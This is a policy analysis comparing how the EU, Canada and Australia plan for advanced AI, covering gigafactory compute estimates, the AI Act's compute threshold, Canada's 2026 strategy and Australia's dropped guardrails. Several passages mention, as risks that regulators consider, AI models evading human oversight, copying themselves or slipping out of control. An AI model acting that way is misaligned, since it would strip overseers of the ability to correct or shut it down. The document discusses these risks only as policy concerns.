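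Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and blamed it on the number of countries and companies that have to agree on projects worth billions. She is probably right about the cause, but we can still infer something about expectations from the delay. By the end of 2026, more than 20 months will have passed since the Commission wrote that the next generation of models would bring a leap towards AGI, and it will not have chosen a site on which to train one. European procurement is slow whatever officials believe about AGI. They can shorten it in an emergency, as they did with vaccines in 2020, but nobody seems to have treated the gigafactories as an emergency.

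### What 100,000 chips could train

The Commission wanted the gigafactories to help Europe lead the next wave of models, and it is possible to check roughly whether they could. Training a model consists of an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ of them a second. In practice developers get about 40 per cent of that, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If a developer had all 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total would be

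100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

The same calculation for the other sites, with EuroHPC JU's minimum sizes, gives the following.

| Site | H100-equivalents | EU money per site | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER today | About 24,000 | Already built | 0.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Medium gigafactory at opening | 25,000 | €100 million, firm | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Large gigafactory at opening | 40,000 | €200 million, firm | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
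| Medium gigafactory, full size | 75,000 | Up to €400 million more, if the next budget allows | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | Up to €800 million more, if the next budget allows | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

Companies rarely publish how much computing they use to train their models, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. By these estimates, a large gigafactory at full size could train about 16 GPT-4s in 100 days, but would need about five months to train one Grok 4.

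Those models will be old by the time the sites open. If a consortium signs its contract in mid-2027 and uses the full 18 months that EuroHPC allows, the first phase will start at the end of 2028. The second phase probably won't be complete before 2029, unless the consortium pays for the extra chips itself. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used for the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If it grew fourfold a year from Grok 4 onward, the largest run at the end of 2028 would use about 185 times as much computing as a full-size large site could provide in 100 days. Shortages of chips and electricity may well make that growth impossible to sustain. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the largest run would still use about 16 times as much as the site could provide in that time.

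The largest American sites are already far bigger. In July 2025 Musk said that Colossus 2, xAI's second large data centre in Memphis, would start with 550,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. Those are equivalent to more than a million H100s, over ten times the minimum for a large gigafactory at full size.

A developer could narrow the gap by training for longer or by using less precise arithmetic, which lets the same chips do more operations. Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, so a developer using a gigafactory in 2028 could probably train a model much more capable than Grok 4. American and Chinese developers will have the same methods, though, so these gains let Europe follow the leading models at lower cost but don't help it catch up.

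The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that one developer gets the whole site. The consortium will have many customers, and EuroHPC asks only for "best efforts" to free up one large block of chips when a public user wants to train a very large model. For large sites, EuroHPC plans to start by using 60 per cent of its computing time for hardware access and model-building tools, and 40 per cent for ready-to-use AI services, which it considers most relevant to public administrations and small companies. For medium sites, the initial split is even. EuroHPC can adjust the mix slightly in the first contract and freely in later ones, but initially setting aside 40 or 50 per cent of its time for services such as document processing and translation suggests that it does not expect these machines to produce AGI.

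The Commission's text and its purchases suggest that it held different expectations at different times. In April 2025 it wrote about leading the next wave of models on the way to AGI. By July 2026 it was buying computing capacity that would let European developers train good models some way behind the leading ones, and let hospitals and ministries run them. The second aim is easier to defend on this budget, but it gives Europe little chance of being the first to train an AGI, if anyone does.

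### The AI Act's threshold

The EU also uses the number of training operations to decide which models need the closest supervision. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A large gigafactory at full size would pass that threshold in about three days, and a medium one at its opening size would pass it in under twelve. Any developer who used a good part of a site for a serious training run would soon come under these rules.

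The company must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company can argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computing suggests, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the computing threshold. Computing is only a proxy for capability, but it is useful because a company knows how much it will use before it knows what the model can do.

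Legislators did not choose the 10²⁵ threshold as a forecast of when models would become dangerous. When they agreed on the law in December 2023, very few models besides GPT-4 had passed it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Because the threshold is fixed while frontier models are trained with more compute, it covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Legislators foresaw this and let the Commission change the threshold without new legislation.

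They also defined "high-impact capabilities" by comparing models with one another rather than with humans. A model has these capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. A system that could do most office work would fall into the same legal category as GPT-4, and its maker would have the same duties, though fulfilling them would take far more work.

The AI Act comes closer to addressing advanced AI in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's reasons and create no duties of their own. Recital 110 lists risks such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with chemical or biological weapons, and cyberattacks. It also lists failures to keep models under control and aligned with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. EU law therefore already included the worry about self-improving systems, without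 saying when they might arise, two years before von der Leyen raised it in Parliament in September 2026.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns those reasons into practical steps. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Signatories must consider capabilities including long-term planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research.

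The Code has no separate level for human-level AI, but it covers automated AI research, which Negele and colleagues describe as the first of four milestones on the way to AGI. The drafters therefore prepared for part of what people mean by the term. They also went further than most governments on dates by requiring companies to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level reached so far. Companies must define these levels, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and can give the estimate as a range or a probability.

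The EU has thus avoided making a dated forecast in its law while asking AI companies to make one. This is a much stronger monitoring provision than Canada's promise to keep its strategy under review, because it covers specific capabilities and draws on the people who know most about unreleased models. But the forecasts come from companies with an interest in the answer, which was also the scientists' complaint about von der Leyen's sources, and the companies define their own risk levels too. The EU AI Office can test models, so it can at least compare these forecasts with what the companies later build, which nobody could do with a chief executive's blog post.

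### Whether the gigafactories need AGI to be worth building

Shrishak and Birhane argue that the Commission has written speculation into policy, and their best evidence is the Action Plan. Their criticism is reasonable, because the plan contains an unsourced expectation and launched a programme now meant to cost €30 billion.

It is less clear that the expectation of AGI caused the programme. EuroHPC's objectives for the 2026 call concern sovereignty, competitiveness and access for European researchers and companies, not AGI. Either the Commission never needed the AGI argument, or it started the programme partly because of it and later found reasons that were easier to defend. The published documents fit both explanations. The first seems more likely, because officials worried about Europe's dependence on foreign technology long before 2025.

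The main argument for the gigafactories that does not assume AGI is the EU's dependence on foreign technology. The EU relies on other countries for over 80 per cent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). A hospital or a defence supplier may not want its data on machines subject to foreign court orders, and European researchers need large computers even if AI improves only slowly.

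The gigafactories would only partly reduce this dependence. Virkkunen has acknowledged that Europe can't yet make the chips, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. In March 2026 KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, urged EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which non-European cloud companies held a dominant position. EuroHPC does require each project to have a coordinator under European control, and it screens users of the whole site. But it exempts the capacity rented by large customers, including foreign cloud companies, from many of its sovereignty rules, because such customers can make a site financially viable in its early years.

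Demand is the harder problem. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays a report, based on three participants in the bidding, that the companies that were expected to benefit were losing confidence in the business model. Industry experts said that very few firms want to rent computing power to train their own models. They put current demand at about 30 per cent for training and 70 per cent for running existing models. This account is second-hand, its sources are anonymous, and bidders who want better terms have a reason to sound pessimistic, but it is consistent with the repeated delays.

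If the experts are right, the gigafactories would be too small to train models that compete at the frontier, and larger than most European companies need for training. They make more sense as places to run models. Firms and ministries will need somewhere secure to use AI even if it remains a productivity tool. They will need much more computing capacity if it reaches human level, because every copy at work takes up chips, and a country with few chips could do little of that work at home. The investment is therefore easier to justify under both views of the future if the Commission drops the claim about leading the next generation. Europe would still need good models to run, which it could get from its own developers or from foreign ones that publish theirs for anyone to download.

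## Canada's 2026 strategy, AI for All

The Government of Canada made the case for a public supercomputer and large data centres without mentioning AGI, whereas the European Commission cited AGI to justify large computing sites. Carney launched Canada's strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026), the strategy has six "pillars", ranging from online safety law to alliances with other democracies, and more than C$2 billion for programmes, some of them already announced.

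The French version, *Stratégie nationale d’intelligence artificielle du Canada* (2026), comes from the ministry in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). Like the English version, it mentions neither AGI ("intelligence artificielle générale", or "IAG") nor superintelligence.

### The wording in English and French

The Government of Canada came closest to a view of AI's future when it described the pace of change. It wrote that what people see today "is only the beginning", and that technological, social and geopolitical forces are driving change "in unexpected ways and at staggering speeds". The French wording is milder, with the same forces bringing "des changements rapides, souvent imprévisibles" (rapid, often unpredictable changes). The closing admission that AI is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate is also milder in French, where no strategy can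 *fully* anticipate it. Both versions are official, so the word "staggering" is weak evidence of what ministers expect. That sentence is also only partly about AI, since the geopolitical forces presumably include Canada's trade dispute with the United States.

The government's promise to review the plan lets officials change programmes as AI improves, but the government has not offered to reconsider whether wide adoption is a good aim. It described its six pillars as "an enduring foundation" and said that their implementation must adapt. In the conclusion, it said that it had deliberately built the plan around trust, opportunity, sovereignty and widespread adoption. If AI began to replace workers in large numbers or became hard to control, the aim of wide adoption would be the first thing to reconsider.

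Two other commitments could at least help the government notice changes. It will spend $50 million (all dollar figures for Canada are Canadian) to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly to track emerging risks, and it will use a Statistics Canada programme to follow AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Both commitments are more concrete than the promise of a review because they require somebody to produce findings, but they don't require anybody to act on those findings.

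The pledge to work with frontier companies against cyber and national security threats is the only action in the plan aimed at dangers from the most advanced systems. The rest of the plan is mostly about deepfakes, bias, privacy, fraud and unsafe chatbots. The pledge depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation, because the Canadian government has not proposed duties like those that the AI Act places on developers of the largest models.

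### Cohere and LawZero

The government devoted one page to two Canadian organisations "at the frontier". Cohere, a Toronto company founded in 2019, sells language models to businesses and governments. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in Montréal in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. According to the government, LawZero intends its systems to oversee the AI agents that frontier laboratories deploy, and its mission is to keep "increasingly capable AI" aligned with human interests.

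"Increasingly capable" is the closest the government came to naming AGI. The phrase could describe anything from a slightly better chatbot to systems far beyond human ability. Bengio has been much more direct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper in which he and colleagues set out the research behind LawZero, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It could estimate how likely another system's planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. The page on LawZero describes this oversight but doesn't mention superintelligent agents, which are the reason Bengio wants it.

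Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, told The New York Times in 2025 that the technology developers are building today is not sufficient to reach AGI. The government thus praised both an organisation whose founder fears superintelligence and a company whose co-founder doubts that current methods lead even to AGI. It could do so because it took no side. It also used "frontier" loosely, since it presented Cohere's main strength as handling sensitive data securely, which is valuable to a bank or a ministry but is different from having one of the most capable models.

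The government hopes that Canadian safety research, if "scaled commercially", will become a world-leading solution. Ministers seem to see AI safety partly as a product that Canada could export, and they may be right that foreign buyers would pay for it. But the government also noted that LawZero is a non-profit so that market and political pressures do not affect its work, which makes it an awkward starting point for an export business.

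### From the 2017 strategy to the lapsed AI law

Canada's first AI strategy, in 2017, was mainly a plan to keep researchers in the country. The government put $125 million into it and more than $443 million into a second phase that began in June 2022, according to ISED (2024).

That same month, five months before ChatGPT's release, ministers introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill, Bill C-27. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics objected that Parliament would be approving a law without knowing what it covered. In late 2023 the minister at the time, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed high-impact uses, such as hiring, health care and policing. He also proposed separate duties for general-purpose AI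 systems, which would have brought Canadian law closer to the EU's. Meanwhile he offered companies a voluntary code for advanced generative AI.

Bengio appeared before the House of Commons industry committee in early 2024 and urged members to pass the act quickly. The committee was still studying it when Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, which ended every bill that had not passed. The act lapsed because Trudeau's government was collapsing, so its end is not evidence of how likely Canadian legislators thought AGI was.

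The decision not to revive it is more informative. In June 2025 Solomon, the new AI minister, said that Canada would put less weight on warnings and regulation. A year later he promised new privacy and online safety laws, but no general AI law and no duties specific to general-purpose models. This choice is easier to explain if he expected AI's main harms to come from how people use it. A minister who expected human-level systems within a few years might also have made it, for instance because he thought a country of Canada's size couldn't regulate American laboratories on its own.

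### The task force and the consultation

Solomon set up an AI Strategy Task Force in September 2025 and held a public consultation throughout October. Government of Canada (2025) lists the task force's members by theme, including commercialising AI, scaling up Canadian companies, and safety and public trust. The safety group included Mary Wells, an engineering dean, Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, and Taylor Owen, who studies technology and democracy at McGill University. The security group included Sam Ramadori, executive director of LawZero, an organisation that exists because of concerns about superintelligence.

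Pineau's advice helps to explain this omission. The Logic reported that she proposed a "taxonomy of risks" limited to those that people can see and measure and that cause material harm. Her examples were chatbots that encourage self-harm or defame somebody. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* also quotes a call to "aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" about AI or risk a backlash.

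A strong argument for Pineau's rule is that regulators can act on a risk they can measure. But the rule excludes AGI, because nobody can measure the harm done by a system that doesn't exist yet. *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, a paper on AGI, argues instead that governments should start preparing now because timelines are uncertain and possibly short. The two positions are partly compatible, because evaluators can already measure some abilities that would matter in an AGI, such as hacking or working for hours without help. A government could accept Pineau's rule and still monitor those abilities.

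In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Owen dealt with AI that Canadians already use. He recommended amending privacy law and passing an online harms law that would cover AI platforms. The government has promised laws on both subjects.

The public part drew more than 11,300 respondents, a record for the ministry. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) summarises their answers, which officials sorted with the help of AI models. A shorter web page of the same name lists bias, privacy, job loss and environmental damage as the key risks. Respondents also preferred sustainable growth to "hype-driven scaling". They may have had views on human-level AI that these summaries don't show. ISED asked them how to speed up safe adoption, help Canadian companies grow, strengthen infrastructure and build trust, but didn't ask what they thought AI would be able to do in ten years.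 A summary of this many answers by theme is also likely to lose opinions that fit none of the themes.

A good deal of the advice reached the strategy, often in a milder form.

| Advice | What the government did with it |
|---|---|
| Online harms and privacy laws (Owen; consultation) | Promised both |
| Risk-based certification of AI (consultation) | Announced a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy products |
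| AI that augments workers and does not replace them (consultation) | Adopted "pro-worker" AI as a goal, with no rule for employers |
| Strict liability and human oversight (consultation) | Promised human oversight of government decisions, with no strict liability |
| A sovereign wealth fund (consultation) | Said it might use its new fund to support Canadian AI companies |

BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* mentions an open letter that objected to the short timeline and to the number of task force members from industry. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Teresa Scassa pointed out that ISED published the task force's reports only in early February 2026, months after the public had answered, and that short deadlines favour those with time and resources. A longer and more balanced consultation might have produced more about advanced AI, but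 the government already knew Bengio's views, having chosen him in early 2025 to chair its Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group. ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* also lists Pineau as a member. In 2023 Bengio had estimated that superhuman AI was five to twenty years away, a range that includes 2034, the year of the government's adoption target.

The opposition Conservatives and left-wing New Democrats both said the strategy missed the mark for nervous Canadians, according to Taylor (2026), in *As Carney releases his government AI strategy, Conservatives, NDP warn it misses*. Their complaint is about reassuring the public, which a government could do without deciding whether AGI is coming.

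### The growth that the targets assume

Since the government didn't state an expectation, its numbers are the best guide to one. The most useful is a forecast that wider use of AI will raise labour productivity, or output per worker, by 0.3 to 1.1 per cent a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". Compounded over the eight years to 2034, that comes to

1.003⁸ − 1 ≈ 2.4 per cent, and 1.011⁸ − 1 ≈ 9.1 per cent.

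The upper figure would be a big improvement for Canada, where productivity has grown by roughly 1 per cent a year since 2000. The Government of Canada did not name a source for the range. It resembles estimates that OECD economists published in 2025, which went up to 1.3 percentage points a year for the United States and Britain. The economists based their estimates on the gains workers get from existing AI tools, and much of the range came from different assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt them. If the Canadian forecast has a similar basis, it mostly reflects wider use of today's AI.

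The other figures are harder to use. The government wants to support a 3 per cent rise in GDP, "representing nearly $200 billion", but gave no date. Canada's GDP is a little over $3 trillion, so 3 per cent is about $100 billion. The $200 billion may be a total over several years, since the Prime Minister's launch release mentions it alongside a five-year period, but neither text explains how it was calculated. The government also cited estimates that generative AI alone could add $187 billion a year by 2030. That would be around 6 per cent of GDP, more than the top of the government's own productivity forecast would deliver by then.

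A rough calculation shows how far these figures are from a world with AGI. Suppose that cognitive tasks take up half of all working hours, and that AI takes over four-fifths of those tasks at negligible cost. Work that took 100 hours of human labour would then take 60. If all displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, the same workforce could do 100 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.67 times as much work. Output would rise by less, because the workers would have to share the existing machines and buildings. Textbook growth models account for this by raising the amount of labour to a power of about two-thirds, which gives 1.67^(2/3) ≈ 1.41, or an increase in output per worker of about 41 per cent.

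The government hopes that 60 per cent of businesses will use AI by 2034. If those businesses employed 60 per cent of workers and only they made the gain, the average rise would be about 24 per cent.

| Case | Rise in output per worker over eight years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Government forecast, low end | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Government forecast, high end | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| AI does most cognitive work in firms with 60% of workers | 24% | 2.8% |
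| AI does most cognitive work everywhere | 41% | 4.3% |

Running the same formula backwards shows that the government's forecast assumes AI will save between 3.5 and 12 per cent of working hours, or about one and a half to five hours of a forty-hour week. A good assistant could save that much time. Even if the whole 3 per cent GDP target came on top of the highest forecast, the total would be about 12 per cent, half of the lower AGI case.

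Economists disagree widely about such numbers, and my figures of half and four-fifths are only illustrations. The Canadian government is more optimistic than Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI, about 4.6 per cent, by an average cost saving of about 14 per cent. His estimate isn't strictly comparable, because he measured output for a given amount of labour and capital together.

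Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined the other extreme in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). A country can normally use its profits to build more machines but not more workers. If AI could replace workers in nearly every task, profits would buy more AI workers, which would produce more profits. The economy might then grow by 30 per cent a year, making it about eight times as large after eight years. Physical work, regulation and energy shortages could hold back this growth. Erdil and Besiroglu considered explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

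The Canadian numbers therefore imply that the government isn't planning for AI that does most cognitive work by about 2030 and spreads quickly. They are little evidence of whether it expects AGI to arrive in 2033, or expects most firms to be slow to use it. Caution may also explain part of the gap, because a finance ministry that counted on a 41 per cent gain would be in serious trouble if the gain didn't come.

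### Adoption and jobs

The adoption target is administratively ambitious. Businesses' plans implied that the share using AI would rise from 12 to 14.5 per cent in the year to mid-2026. To reach 60 per cent by 2034, the share would then have to rise by almost 6 points a year, more than twice as fast. A firm counts as an adopter if it uses AI at all to produce goods or services, so the target covers how many firms use AI, not how much work it does.

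The Government of Canada blames slow adoption of AI partly on what it calls a translation problem. Among firms that don't use AI, 78 per cent told Statistics Canada that they don't see how it would benefit what they sell. The government proposes loans, advice and examples from each industry. These remedies suit a technology whose uses a small manufacturer needs help to find. If a system could do the accounts, answer customers and write tenders as well as a firm's own staff, few owners would need a government adviser to see its use, though they might well need help to trust it.

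The 250,000 jobs that the government links to AI by 2031 equal just over 1 per cent of Canada's employment of about 21 million. In one place the government hopes to help create "up to" 250,000 jobs, and in another it projects "over" 250,000. Both figures count new jobs without subtracting any lost to AI, though the government acknowledges that some will go. A chart in the strategy mentions shrinking entry-level roles, and the government also wants to soften "transition shocks" in the mostly female occupations that AI may disrupt first.

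The planned help for workers suits a modest disruption. In the calculation above, AI that did most cognitive work everywhere would take on 40 per cent of all working hours, equal to the work of more than 8 million Canadians. The government's main job measure is to provide up to 90,000 jobs and placements for young people. For mid-career workers, it will begin by assessing existing training.

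## Australia's Senate inquiry, dropped guardrails and National AI Plan

Australia's government, like Canada's, planned legal duties for companies that build powerful AI models but never enacted them. Ministers proposed the duties in September 2024, a Senate committee backed them that November, and ministers set them aside in December 2025, seven months after winning a large majority. It seems unlikely that they did so because they had come to expect less of AI, since officials had based their case for the duties mostly on what AI could already do.

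### The guardrails proposal of September 2024

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. Companies that build or use such systems would have to test them before and after release, tell users and authorities how they work, and take responsibility for managing the risks. The public had a month to comment. The government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis's *Taking responsibility* (2024).

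AI could fall into either of two high-risk categories. The first covered systems with known or foreseeable uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The second covered general-purpose models, regardless of their intended use. Officials noted that these models can perform tasks their developers never intended, so a regulator who relies only on a list of uses will miss some. This argument already applied to the chatbots of 2024, and it gets stronger as models improve.

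The department defined a general-purpose model as one that people can use, or adapt, "for a variety of purposes". The definition set no minimum level of ability or computing, whereas the EU presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ training operations. One of the department's examples was DALL-E, which makes pictures. The Reserve Bank of Australia complained in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* that the department's description "lacks specificity". Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group that works on severe risks, argued in *Mandatory Guardrails* that a single set of duties for every model would regulate some too heavily, others too lightly, or both. Officials who were mainly worried about AGI would probably have separated the few most capable models from the rest.

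The department's boldest claim about the present was that general-purpose models could "perform levels of human-like general cognition previously only seen in humans". Taken literally, this means that human-like thinking had arrived by 2024, earlier than von der Leyen's date, and that an image generator was among the models capable of it. Three pages later, the department wrote more carefully that language models can behave in ways that would require general cognitive abilities in a human. This wording leaves open whether the models have those abilities, and is probably what officials meant.

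Most of the harms the department described had already happened, including biased hiring software, a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, and AI imitations of First Nations art. The department also named foreign disinformation campaigns and easier cybercrime as threats to national security. The Senate committee's summary of the same proposal, in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, adds catastrophic harm, for example through weaponisation, and uncertainty about the harms that might arise as AI changes. Officials gave this uncertainty as a reason for rules that can adapt to new kinds of AI.

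That last point comes closest to planning for stronger AI, though it doesn't include a forecast. The department also defined "agentic AI", which pursues a goal through many steps with little or no human oversight, before such products were common. It also cited the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, so at least some Australian officials had read the research that Bengio's panel was assembling. The government's nomination of a panel member could not show that.

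Ministers had gone further in January 2024, when they responded to an earlier consultation. The Parliament of Australia quotes their promise to support global action on AI risks, including "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI", which is the strongest language about advanced AI in any of these Australian documents. They listed these risks separately from "near-term risks" to individuals and institutions, which suggests that they expected the danger to humanity to come from later systems. However, they gave no date and did not mention AGI, and their promise to cooperate internationally committed them to little.

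### What the Senate committee heard and recommended

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024. The committee received 245 public submissions, held six hearings, and reported in November. Its chair, Tony Sheldon, belonged to the governing Labor Party.

The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* (2024), the first chapter of the senators' final report, defines AGI as a field of research that tries to create systems with human-like intelligence and the ability to teach themselves. The senators told readers to think of *The Terminator* or *I, Robot*. The rest of the definition came from an Amazon Web Services web page, which calls AGI "theoretical". The senators also quoted that page's description of ordinary AI as software that can solve difficult tasks "with human-level performance". The two definitions together suggest that human-level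 AI already exists and that AGI is still fiction.

The Senate committee defined frontier models as general-purpose systems with capabilities that could severely threaten public safety and global security, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control. Because this definition is based on danger rather than on which models lead at the time, a leading model counts as "frontier" only once somebody thinks it is dangerous.

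The committee gave frontier models and catastrophic risk four paragraphs, compared with fourteen for privacy and data security. Most of those four paragraphs restate the Bletchley Declaration, which Australia signed in November 2023 and which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several witnesses asked for more. Greg Sadler, who runs Good Ancestors, wanted an Australian safety institute on the British model to study "frontier safety risks with next generation models". Good Ancestors also proposed changing biosecurity rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, which would be useful even if AI stopped improving. According to Medianet (2024), Microsoft suggested that Australia risked falling behind countries that already had safety institutes.

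The committee concluded that preventing catastrophic uses was "a key consideration" in regulating AI. It recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the whole economy, the broadest of the three legal options the department had offered. It also wanted general-purpose models explicitly listed as high-risk.

Its reasons for listing them were secrecy about training data, the developers' market power, their use of copyrighted and personal material without consent, and the breadth of possible uses. It was also annoyed with Amazon, Meta and Google, whose representatives had avoided many of its questions. None of these complaints depends on models improving further.

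The committee made thirteen recommendations: three on the new law, three on workers, three on copyright, two on automated decisions, one on Australian AI capability and one on data centres. It did not recommend a safety institute or any plan in case AI becomes much more capable. It had heard the case for both, which makes the omission more telling. But far more witnesses addressed bias, copyright and work than catastrophic risk, and a committee's recommendations tend to reflect the evidence it receives.

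In their *Dissenting report*, Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds wrote that an AI act should be "a last resort", for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill, because it would hold back productivity. They also called the government's two years of inaction "a disgrace" and referred to "exponential improvements in AI capabilities". It is hard to see how a government could have acted quickly on that view without making new rules. The Australian Greens, by contrast, objected that the focus on high-risk AI neglected everyday uses, and asked for a national strategy.

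Pocock (2024), an independent senator, went furthest. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* called for a guardrails bill in the next sitting period and money for a national AI safety centre in the next budget. In comments on the committee's interim report that October, he had written that AI posed significant risks to "human civilisation as we know it" and was the first tool that could create new ideas entirely on its own. He was describing AI that existed in 2024, so even he did not predict a future level of capability and ask the government to prepare for it.

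### Why ministers preferred existing law

In November 2024 the guardrails were still the industry department's key AI project for the whole economy, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Policy and regulatory environment*, a chapter from another inquiry. After the May 2025 election, Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed them. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had finished checking existing laws for gaps.

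The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Australian Government (2026), the official response to the Senate committee, sets out the plan's three goals: capture the opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. For the third goal, ministers chose to rely on existing laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and workplace safety. They also funded an AI Safety Institute, which will test frontier models and advise ministers but will not be a regulator.

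This reversed the government's earlier view of the same laws.

| Date | Occasion | The government's view of existing law |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Response to the first AI consultation | Does not sufficiently address AI's risks, particularly from high-risk uses and frontier models |
| September 2024 | Guardrails proposal | "Not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI |
| March 2026 | Response to the Senate committee | "Robust", and the foundation for dealing with AI's risks |

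In between, Parliament had made clear that the crime of sharing sexual images without consent covers AI fakes, and had passed a first set of privacy reforms. Neither change concerns frontier models, so neither can explain why the government stopped describing the law on those models as inadequate.

The best argument for relying on existing law is that it already covers much of what people do with AI. Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, told the Senate committee that an employer who discriminates through software is still discriminating. She wanted new rules only where AI creates new gaps in the law. Existing regulators also know their industries, and a second set of duties would cost companies money and might add little safety.

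The international case for guardrails had also weakened. In 2024 the department had pointed to Canada's proposed AI act, a planned British bill and the new EU law, and wanted Australia's rules to fit with them. By December 2025 Canada's act had lapsed, Britain had not introduced its bill, and the European Commission had proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so an Australian law would have matched the laws of fewer partners than ministers had expected.

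In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the legal and technology scholars Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) had agreed with the government's first assessment and wrote that neither Australia's laws nor its systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose. The department had found that many laws assume a human makes each decision, and that people harmed by AI may struggle to prove their case if they can't find out how a model works. The Senate committee added that changing laws one at a time would leave gaps between them, and that Parliament would have to keep revising many acts as AI changed.

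The disagreement matters most for the strongest models. Existing law mostly governs particular uses and offers remedies after harm, whereas the guardrails would have required developers to look for dangers first. If a foreign company's model helped somebody attack a water utility, criminal law would cover the attacker, and consumer law might apply to the company if it had misled its customers. But no law on the government's list clearly requires the company to test beforehand whether its model could give such help.

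Ministers could reply that the AI Act already requires the largest developers to run such tests, so Australians benefit without a law of their own. The Kingston AI Group, which represents Australian AI researchers, told the Senate committee that it preferred an audit body that holds companies to their own claims over an attempt to regulate an industry based largely overseas. Relying on the AI Act is reasonable for a middle-sized country, but Australian officials would depend on European ones for information and enforcement, and the EU has no duty to look for risks that matter only in Australia.

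Neither side's argument depends on when AGI might arrive. The duties on general-purpose models were originally justified by unforeseen uses, so ministers who expected AI to improve quickly would have had more reason to keep them. Dropping the guardrails is therefore weak evidence that ministers expected slow progress. A change of minister, the Productivity Commission's advice and the wish to attract investment explain the decision at least as well.

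### The response to the Senate committee

The government tabled its response on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the committee reported, according to the Australian Government's page about the response. It answered the recommendations in groups, by theme. The response did not explicitly reject a dedicated AI law, and it did not mention AGI or the guardrails.

Ministers compared AI with electricity and the internet, and called it "a powerful general-purpose technology", which is economists' term for any invention that spreads through the whole economy. The term is easy to confuse with "general-purpose AI". In 2024 "general-purpose" had described models that needed special duties because nobody could foresee all their uses, but in 2026 ministers used it for a technology they wanted everyone to adopt. The comparison with electricity leaves out much of what worried the department two years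 earlier, including the possibility that AI could evade human control.

The government promised to consider further action "as new frontier AI capabilities emerge". This is a monitoring provision, but the examples that follow are mostly about apps that create fake nudes, copyright, medical software and AI in schools. Three items deal with severe risks. The Department of Home Affairs expects AI "almost certainly" to amplify national security risks and perhaps create unknown ones. The department also coordinates a group of agencies on AI and synthetic biology. The government's general crisis plan would apply to any major AI incident. The promise is stronger than Canada's because it has an institute behind it, but, as in Canada, ministers did not name any capability that would require them to act.

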